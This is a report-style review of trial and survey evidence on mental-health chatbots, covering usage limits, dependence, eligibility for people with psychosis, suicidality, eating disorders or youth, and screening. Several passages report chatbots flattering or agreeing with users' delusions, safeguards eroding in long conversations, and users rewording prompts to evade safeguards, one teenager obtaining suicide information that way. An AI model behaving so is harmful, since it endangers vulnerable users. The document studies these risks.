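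Therabot's weekly use is uncertain because the sources disagree about the period measured. The summary of Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues' *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* gives average use as about six hours over four weeks, or 93 minutes a week. But it also reports that one participant used Therabot on 60 days, which is impossible in four weeks, and Dartmouth says the six hours were spread "throughout the trial", which lasted eight weeks. In either case, the average user opened Therabot on 24 days and talked for about 15 minutes each time.

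The minutes may not be strictly comparable either. Kai's users spent about 4.5 minutes per message, compared with 1.4 for Therabot's users. This may be partly because Kai's users wrote long messages, averaging 88 words, but the researchers may also have estimated time differently.

People who come to serious harm can use chatbots far more than participants in Therabot's trial did. The 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages with chatbots, and some did so within a few months. If users wrote half of those messages, and each took as long as a message to Therabot, they spent an average of about 245 hours, 40 times the average in the trial. A few very heavy users probably raise this average a good deal. We also can't tell from the logs how many people talk to a chatbot for 245 hours without coming to harm.

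Harm doesn't always depend on total use. Ms A, who used ChatGPT to look for her dead brother, became psychotic after a couple of sleepless nights. An end date eight weeks away would not have helped her, but a limit on one night's use might have.

A cap on conversation length would also have missed much of the use in Moore and colleagues' logs, where half of the 4,761 conversations had about 14 messages or fewer. One user got the chatbot to write a message that preserved its personality, then pasted it into new conversations to continue where the old ones had stopped.

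### Time, loneliness and dependence

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the four weeks lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than people who spent less. Dependence rose about three times as steeply with daily use as loneliness did.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI researchers Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed the same trial by dividing participants into ten equal groups by total time of use. The heaviest users became significantly more dependent and socialised less. But only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the results miss any change during the first week.

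Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users, comparing heavy users of the voice feature with a random sample of that feature's users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Even among roughly 6,000 heavy users, most rarely showed signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or expressing affection, but a small minority showed some of these signs in more than half of their conversations. Data on the average user would therefore be a poor basis for a daily limit meant to protect the people who most need it.

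None of this shows that time with a chatbot causes harm, because lonely people may talk for longer. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students used the chatbot for 124 minutes a week and the least lonely for 61. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but can't account for what happens during the study. If two people begin equally lonely and one goes through a break-up in the second week, the break-up could lead her both to talk to ChatGPT more and to finish the month lonelier.

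Causation may run both ways. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use then deepened their isolation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. Both papers concern companionship more than treatment, and studies that follow people over time still don't assign them to heavy or light use.

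The trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants, offers a better clue. How long people had used ChatGPT each day made almost no difference to how much their loneliness fell. If time spent were the problem, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and all of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest difference between heavy and moderate users.

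### More use, more improvement

Studies of purpose-built chatbots often find the opposite of Fang and colleagues' result. Among Kai's users, every 100 extra messages were associated with a GAD-7 anxiety score about one point lower, after adjustment for initial anxiety. The loneliest students, who used Kai most, also improved most. In an earlier version of the Ash pilot's results, Hull and colleagues found that more minutes of use were associated with larger drops in depression, but only in the two groups that were improving.

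Like the loneliness results, these are correlations and don't establish that use caused the change. Someone who feels better after a week with Kai has a reason to keep using it, while someone who feels worse may stop, so improvement could lead to more messages rather than the other way around. Supporters of purpose-built chatbots can't dismiss Fang and colleagues' link between time and loneliness as mere correlation and then treat their own correlation as proof that more use helps.

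Total time may be the wrong measure. McAlister and colleagues studied 112 people who had used Mental at least five times. Those with long sessions clustered together had the mildest symptoms, averaging 3.5 on a 24-point version of the PHQ-9, and those with short sessions spread evenly over time had the worst, averaging 10.6. These results don't justify prescribing long sessions, because the researchers measured symptoms only once, and people who feel bad every day have more reason to check in every day. A survey of young adults, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), similarly suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and whether that frequency is changing, may be better signs of dependence than session length.

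### A month of short conversations

The best evidence on repeated use comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 talked to one only once. The researchers randomly assigned how friendly the chatbot was and whether the conversations covered emotional subjects or politics.

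Over the month, participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot but sadder when conversations ended. About 23% liked the chatbot less over time but became more attached to it, which the researchers consider an early sign of dependency. People who discussed emotional subjects for a month had no better emotional health than people who did so once, and slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics daily.

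Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so they can't attribute differences between those groups to repetition. They did randomly assign the chatbot's friendliness and the subject of conversation, and both affected attachment. These effects occurred with no more than about 50 minutes of use a week, so a limit of an hour a day would not have prevented them.

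The result also complicates the case for end dates. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. An end date may reveal an existing attachment, but it can also be upsetting in itself. Therapists normally prepare patients for the last session, and clinics could do the same before a chatbot course ends.

### What changes in long conversations

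Limiting the length of a conversation makes most sense if the chatbot gets worse as the conversation goes on. Moore and colleagues found that the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They suggest that safeguards in such areas may weaken over many turns. They also cite an experiment in which language models gave substantially different answers to questions such as a moral dilemma after ten rounds of discussion. At the pace of Therabot's users, ten rounds would take about 15 minutes.

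A changed answer isn't necessarily a safety failure, though, and in one test by the makers of Ash, models almost always kept refusing despite long attempts to persuade them otherwise. Ms A's case is more worrying because ChatGPT went from caution to encouragement within hours. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a chatbot's first reply may not predict how it will respond later in a long conversation.

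If the problem is that safeguards weaken, a company can also change the product. OpenAI says it now moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. This could work better than a time limit, which might miss short, dangerous conversations and interrupt long, harmless ones.

### Reminders and restrictions in force

Most existing limits are reminders that users can ignore. OpenAI's *Optimizing ChatGPT* announced "gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks", which began in August 2025. According to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, a pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break, and the user selects "Keep chatting" to go on. OpenAI did not announce how often the pop-up would appear.

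The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators of companion chatbots to show users they know to be minors a break reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the reminder must also say that the chatbot is not human.

Three hours is more than twice what the average Kai user spent in a week. A teenager who has four separate 45-minute conversations might never see a reminder, and neither might one whose age the operator doesn't know. The law also requires operators to report each year how many users they referred to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Those reports may help show how often users are in danger, but they probably won't show whether users took breaks.

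Character.AI went further and announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. This ban avoids having to decide how many minutes of use are safe.

It is hard to find evidence that any of these measures changes how people use chatbots, let alone how they feel. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, one group gave up AI for two weeks, a much stronger measure than a reminder. Two weeks after it ended, that group reported using AI less than the control group did. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If two weeks without AI doesn't clearly change later use, a pop-up reminder probably won't change it much.

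### What a cap could cost

A strict session limit could end a conversation just as a user is about to say that they want to die. Developers already disagree about whether a chatbot should cut off a user in crisis. A company could exempt emergencies from the limit, but it would then depend on software to detect them, and some users would learn to mention suicide to get more time.

Caps would also affect lonely people most. A limit of 90 minutes a week would have cut off the average student in Kai's loneliest group, who seemed to benefit most, but not the average student in the least lonely group. Someone cut off by one chatbot can also open another. Zhao and colleagues had to block 36 web addresses to keep participants away from AI.

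For many purpose-built chatbots, dropout is a more common problem than overuse. Only 61% of Kai's users were still active in the twelfth week, and 43% of Ash's users had a session in weeks seven to ten. A session cap would not affect most of these people, who might benefit more from a reminder to come back or from someone asking why they stopped.

### Assigning the limit at random

To find out whether limits help, researchers would have to assign them at random. They could recruit distressed people who already confide in ChatGPT and give one group unlimited use, one group break reminders and one group a cap of, say, 20 minutes a day. Everyone would have the same version of the chatbot and the same access to human help in a crisis. The researchers would measure depression, loneliness, sleep and time with other people for several months, and check whether people with a cap had switched to another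 chatbot. They would have to compare the groups as assigned, because people who choose to talk longer may differ in other ways from those who talk less.

Whom they recruit would matter a great deal. Suppose a cap improves depression by half a standard deviation in people who would otherwise exceed it, but only one user in ten would. The average effect across all users is then 0.05, and the usual sample-size formula gives

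*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people per group

If the researchers recruited only people who already exceeded the cap, they would need about 63 per group. The trial would be manageable even after allowing for dropouts and a much smaller benefit. It would still be too small to detect rare events such as suicide or psychosis.

An end date needs a different test, such as randomly choosing half of the users to stop after eight weeks while the rest continue, as in some trials of medicines. If those who stopped did as well as those who continued, a clinic could end the course at that point with some confidence. If they relapsed, researchers would need to follow them for longer to distinguish a lasting loss of benefit from a few bad weeks after losing the chatbot.

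## Indications: who should use a chatbot, for what, and how they are prepared

Unlike a medicine, ChatGPT has no label listing the conditions it treats (indications) and the people who shouldn't use it (contraindications). Trials of purpose-built chatbots would support recommending them only for adults with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who aren't suicidal, psychotic or manic. Researchers excluded many of the people clinicians worry about most, so we know little about whether a chatbot would help or harm them.

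### Whom the trials admitted

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's public registration *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders* states who could take part in the Therabot trial. ISRCTN's public registration *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025) states who could take part in the Kai trial. The table also includes Ash's pilot and the trial that compared ChatMind with ChatGPT.

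| Study | Age | Symptoms required | Main exclusions | People already in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 18 and over | Depression, anxiety or disordered eating, by questionnaire | Active suicidality, bipolar disorder, active psychosis | Admitted |
| Kai | Students, 18 to 35 | Mild to moderate distress | Active suicidal thoughts, psychosis, bipolar disorder | Excluded |
| Ash pilot | 18 to 85 | 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 | Suicidal thoughts beyond a set level, psychotic disorders, severe substance misuse | Admitted |
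| ChatMind and ChatGPT | Adults | None | Non-native English speakers | Excluded if psychiatric |

Average PHQ-9 depression scores at the start ranged from about 8 (mild) in Kai's trial to about 15 (between the thresholds for moderate and severe) in Ash's pilot. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, left out people at risk of suicide, people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and children under 14, so it doesn't fill the gaps in the evidence for these groups.

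Many people who confide in chatbots could not have joined these trials. Kai's trial excluded people currently in treatment, which alone would have ruled out 71% of the adults in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey. When Hull and colleagues recruited for Ash's pilot, 546 of the 845 people who had passed the earlier checks didn't meet the clinical criteria, though some probably had too few symptoms rather than too much risk.

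Researchers often exclude people from trials as a precaution, before anyone knows whether the treatment would harm them, so a trial's exclusions are not a list of contraindications. Therabot's trial therefore provides no evidence either way about a woman with bipolar disorder, and her doctor has to rely on weaker evidence.

### Who gained more

Kai helped lonely students most. Shoshani and colleagues tested whether its effect depended on four traits that students reported at the start. Two of these were anxious attachment, which means fearing rejection and looking for reassurance in close relationships, and avoidant attachment, which means keeping an emotional distance in them. The table shows Kai's estimated benefit in points on the GAD-7 anxiety scale.

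| Trait | Benefit when the trait is high | Benefit when it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Anxious attachment | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Avoidant attachment | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Social support | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The researchers tested these four traits against five outcomes. A simple correction for 20 tests would require a *p*-value below 0.0025, and only loneliness meets that threshold, for both anxiety and depression. However, a chance finding is somewhat less likely because the registration lists the prediction that all four traits would matter, particularly for anxiety.

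Loneliness isn't necessarily a reason to choose a chatbot over a person, because lonelier students' anxiety improved more than other students' with both Kai and group therapy. Their well-being, however, improved more than other students' with Kai but less with group therapy. Shoshani and colleagues didn't report whether loneliness itself changed, so students could have become less anxious while remaining just as lonely.

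In an exploratory analysis, lonely students' heavier use of the chatbot Kai accounted for their greater improvement in anxiety, but this correlation doesn't justify advising lonely people to use chatbots more.

Ash's pilot offers less guidance about whom to treat. The people who improved started with about the same severity as the 57% who didn't respond. They were slightly older, with an average age of 43.5 in the improving group and 45.2 in the rapidly improving group, compared with 40.0 among non-responders. They also reported a stronger therapeutic alliance with Ash after two weeks, though people who already felt better by then may have rated the chatbot more generously. The rapidly improving group had only 17 people, and the pilot had no control group.

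A clinic could still use the alliance result cautiously. If a patient says after two weeks that the chatbot doesn't understand what she wants, the clinic has reason to ask whether something else would suit her better.

### People with psychosis or mania

The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume for restricting chatbot use by people with psychotic disorders. These people already struggle to tell what is real, and a sycophantic chatbot can strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites a user who stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her she "wasn't actually schizophrenic".

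Holly Dubois, another contributor to the Academy volume, objects to treating a diagnosis as permanent incapacity. Someone with bipolar disorder may have poor judgement during an episode but sound judgement for years between episodes. Dubois notes that more than half of American counties have no psychiatrist, so a ban based on diagnosis could leave such a person with no help or only ChatGPT.

Dubois's main example is Mindstrong Health Services, which enrolled more than 10,000 patients between 2020 and 2023. Patients were eligible if they had a serious mental illness or had recently received inpatient treatment. Software analysed data from their phones, and the company provided care by text, phone and video. In related research that Dubois cites, therapists adjusted how often they saw patients based on a model's predictions of symptom severity. These examples are good support for using AI to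 help clinicians notice changes, such as disrupted sleep, but not for letting a chatbot conduct therapy with someone who is psychotic.

The evidence on therapy chatbots comes mostly from test conversations. Hull and colleagues gave the chatbot Ash ten scenarios involving delusions, hallucinations, mania, suicidal thoughts and obsessive-compulsive disorder, 100 times each. It passed 87.7% of the time, which they say is within the range for human therapists. In a separate test, an AI model simulated users with problems such as psychosis or mania for up to ten turns. Ash's risk score, where lower is better, was 1.39, compared with a median of 4.48 for nine general models. Ash's makers led this work, and tests with simulated patients can't show whether real patients would come to harm, for example by stopping their medication.

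The psychiatrist Daniel Barron suggests judging each task separately. Appointment reminders or general advice on sleep carry little risk for most people, while an open-ended conversation about whether the neighbours are spying could be dangerous. On present evidence, current psychosis or mania should rule out unsupervised therapeutic conversation with an LLM. A past episode should not rule it out automatically, but it is a reason for caution and a plan.

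### People who are suicidal

Kleinman would also restrict chatbots among people "for whom suicide is a possible outcome". That could include almost anyone with serious depression, so a clinic would need a narrower rule. Hull and colleagues used the Columbia scale, a standard set of questions about suicide risk, and excluded people who answered yes to any of questions 3 to 6, which cover methods, intent, plans and behaviour. Someone who wished to be dead but had not thought about a method could still take part.

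The best reason for caution comes from Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, which asked participants whether a chatbot had ever normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one of these had happened to 44% of participants without active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 67% of those with such thoughts, and 19 of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients.

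More frequent use doesn't explain this pattern, because people who used AI more often weren't more likely to report such behaviour. But people at higher risk probably bring up more dangerous subjects, which gives a chatbot more chances to respond badly. The reports are also based on participants' own judgements rather than clinicians' ratings of transcripts.

The same participants reported as much benefit as everyone else. Of the 107 people for whom staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was a very important goal, 61% said AI helped with it often or almost every time. If they were excluded from a purpose-built chatbot, many would presumably keep using the general assistant they already used. Excluding them is therefore easier to justify when a clinic can offer them something better the same day.

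Trials could admit more people with a history of suicidal thoughts without taking large risks. Adam Jaroszewski of Harvard Medical School and colleagues describe a trial of an app for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. The trial excluded people only if they had active suicidal thoughts in the past month. As a result, 40% of its participants had a history of active suicidal thoughts. Similar entry rules would work for a chatbot trial, though the app itself isn't evidence about chatbots.

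Researchers could test whether a chatbot adds anything to full crisis care by giving that care to every participant who is currently suicidal and randomly assigning half of them a chatbot as well. Nobody would lose treatment. Until someone runs such a trial, a chatbot should not be the only help a clinic offers a suicidal patient.

### People with eating disorders

A chatbot that agrees too readily can be especially harmful to people with eating disorders, because they may ask for help with the behaviour that is making them ill. Tessa's dieting advice is the best-known example. Even a well-designed chatbot can't weigh patients or test their blood, and someone with anorexia can be in physical danger while insisting that she feels fine.

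Trial evidence is better for people at high risk of an eating disorder than for people with psychosis. In the Therabot trial, 42% of participants were in this group, and the chatbot reduced their concerns about weight. The National Elf Service reports a 95% interval of 0.07 to 1.18 for the effect size at eight weeks, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to very large.

In the Therabot trial, researchers used a questionnaire to find people at high risk of eating disorders, although Dartmouth's announcement describes the participants as "diagnosed with" depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. The researchers also measured worries about weight, which can improve while someone continues to starve or purge. The trial supports studying chatbots for prevention and early symptoms but can't show that Therabot is safe for someone with anorexia.

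Patients with eating disorders are already using general assistants. Diel and colleagues found that these patients were more likely than others at a German psychotherapy clinic to have consulted a chatbot about their mental health, although their younger age seemed to explain part of the difference. Clinicians who treat them should ask whether they use chatbots for calorie targets and comments on their appearance, as well as for emotional support. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of people with body dysmorphic disorder asking chatbots to judge their attractiveness and receiving vicious insults.

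### Adolescents

None of the studies in the table enrolled anyone under 18. Like the FDA's advisers, Kleinman wants young people's use restricted or carefully controlled. The Academy volume cites research in which 41% of teenagers struggled to tell real medical content from fabricated, and evidence that younger users tend to trust chatbots too much.

In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, younger participants reported relying more on AI and having more bad outcomes, even though they didn't use it more often. All participants were adults, so the result is only weak evidence about 14-year-olds.

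Adolescents also face barriers to ordinary care, such as needing a parent to arrange it, and about one in five young Americans has asked a chatbot for advice when upset. Those excluded from trials can still use ChatGPT. In a survey cited in the Academy volume, 3% of young users of Replika, a companion app, credited it with helping to prevent suicidal thoughts. That could be important, but a survey of users can't show what would have happened without the app.

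In *Adolescents' Well-being While Using a Mobile Artificial Intelligence–Powered Acceptance Commitment Therapy Tool*, Vertsberger, Naor and Winsberg (2022) followed teenagers who had chosen to use an earlier version of Kai. Shoshani and colleagues cite this study as evidence that Kai improves well-being, but teenagers who choose an app and keep answering its questions are hardly typical of teenagers in general.

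Age alone is a crude basis for deciding who should use a chatbot, since a 17-year-old with exam stress has more in common with Kai's students than with a depressed 12-year-old. A reasonable next step would be a supervised trial among older teenagers with mild symptoms, with their agreement and clear rules about what parents and clinicians can see.

### Screening when anyone can sign up

A company could ask every new user about psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Trials screen applicants in roughly this way, but Kai's staff also contacted those whose answers were missing or unclear. An open product would have to rely on the answers alone. People who are afraid to tell a professional about their symptoms may give false answers, and someone who is manic may sincerely report feeling better than ever.

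Everyone in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey had recently had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves, or received emergency or inpatient care, or had a diagnosed condition that was still causing symptoms or needing treatment. Yet 28% said they had used AI because their concern wasn't serious enough for professional help. A questionnaire should ask about specific experiences, because a question about "serious mental health problems" would miss some of these people.

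A child can pass an age check that asks only for a birth date by typing a false one. Requiring an identity document is more reliable, but it removes the anonymity that draws some people to chatbots and excludes adults without documents. Software could estimate age from how someone writes, but it would mistake some adults for children and some children for adults. A teenager using a parent's account could pass all three checks.

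The last method is to look for warning signs in the conversation. Pendse and colleagues describe a proposal to detect themes such as persecution, grandiosity or surveillance, as well as sudden changes in a user's behaviour. This can identify someone who became unwell after signing up. But a novelist writing about a government conspiracy would show the same themes and be flagged too, and detecting a change in behaviour requires the company to keep a history of private conversations. The signs may also appear only after the chatbot has begun to reinforce a delusion.

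Even accurate screening can backfire, depending on where people go next. Suppose a purpose-built chatbot correctly turns away 7,000 people, and 1% of them would have come to serious harm using it. Assume that the risk is 2% with an unscreened assistant and 0.2% with a clinician. If a share *s* of them reach a clinician and the rest use the assistant, the expected number harmed is

7,000 × [0.002*s* + 0.02(1 − *s*)] = 140 − 126*s*

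Without screening, the number would be 70, so screening reduces harm only if *s* is above 70/126, or about 56%. All these risks are invented. If the purpose-built chatbot were as dangerous as the assistant, turning people away would help even if few of them reached a clinician. But a company that turns people away without helping them find care can't assume it has made them safer.

A chatbot could offer users who screen positive a limited service instead of rejecting them. It could keep helping with sleep or appointments, decline to discuss whether a belief is true, and offer a call with a person. Wrongly flagging a user would then do less harm, because that user would lose only part of the service.

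### Telling users what to expect

Psychotherapists usually begin by explaining how therapy works, a practice called *role induction*. The therapist describes her role and methods, the limits of confidentiality, and what the client can do if he feels unsupported. She may also tell him that he is the expert on his own experience and can disagree with her. She has to explain the limits of confidentiality early because he needs to know what she might report before he decides what to tell her.

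People who confide in general assistants rarely get such an introduction. In one interview study that Pendse and colleagues cite, none of the participants started using chatbots for mental health support, and several started with computer programming. By the time they raised a personal problem, they were used to treating the chatbot as an expert. A participant in another study described a chatbot's advice as "pure science".

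People may discover a chatbot's limits when they most need help. Pendse and colleagues report that people in several interview studies felt shocked and rejected when a safeguard cut off a conversation, especially when they couldn't see why one subject was forbidden and another allowed. Someone might talk to a chatbot about their grief for an hour, then get only a hotline number when they mention wanting to die. Some users learned to word their prompts to get around the safeguards, which can be dangerous. One teenager obtained information about suicide this way and later took his own life.

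Pendse and colleagues propose that when a conversation turns to mental health or broad philosophical questions, the chatbot should:

1. Explain what kind of support it can offer, what data it was trained on, and how it produces replies.
2. State what it can't help with and what will trigger a safeguard.
3. Ask what kind of support the user wants.
4. Save the answer in its instructions, so that it can refer back to it later.

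They also suggest an optional *advance directive*, in which a user describes her own warning signs and what should happen if they appear. A man with bipolar disorder might write, while well, that if he stops sleeping and starts planning a business, the chatbot should question the plan and suggest that he call his sister. He may try to cancel the instruction once he is manic, so the company that runs the chatbot would have to decide in advance whether to let him.

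Varadarajan and colleagues' results suggest that many users would welcome this kind of preparation. Participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as the most important of seven qualities they might want in a chatbot's replies, followed by openness about the limits of privacy, with emotional warmth last. Participants whose chatbots had promised confidentiality or acted like a human therapist tended to rely on them more, though the survey can't show that this behaviour caused the reliance.

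The proposal is still untested and has some of the weaknesses of screening, such as relying on software to detect when a conversation has turned personal. A user who only wants help with a spreadsheet may skip an explanation shown when she opens her account, but if it comes too late, she may be too distressed to take it in. Pendse and colleagues warn that extra steps could put people off seeking support and that more information might make a chatbot seem more authoritative. An exact description of what triggers a safeguard could also help someone avoid it.

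A clinic can prepare patients more easily, because a therapist can explain the chatbot in person and check that the patient has understood. A company with a general assistant could show the introduction to a random half of users whose conversations turn personal. Researchers could then ask both groups what the chatbot would do if they mentioned suicide, and whether anyone else might read the conversation. They would also need to check whether people who saw the introduction disclosed less or left sooner, and how they reacted when a safeguard interrupted them.
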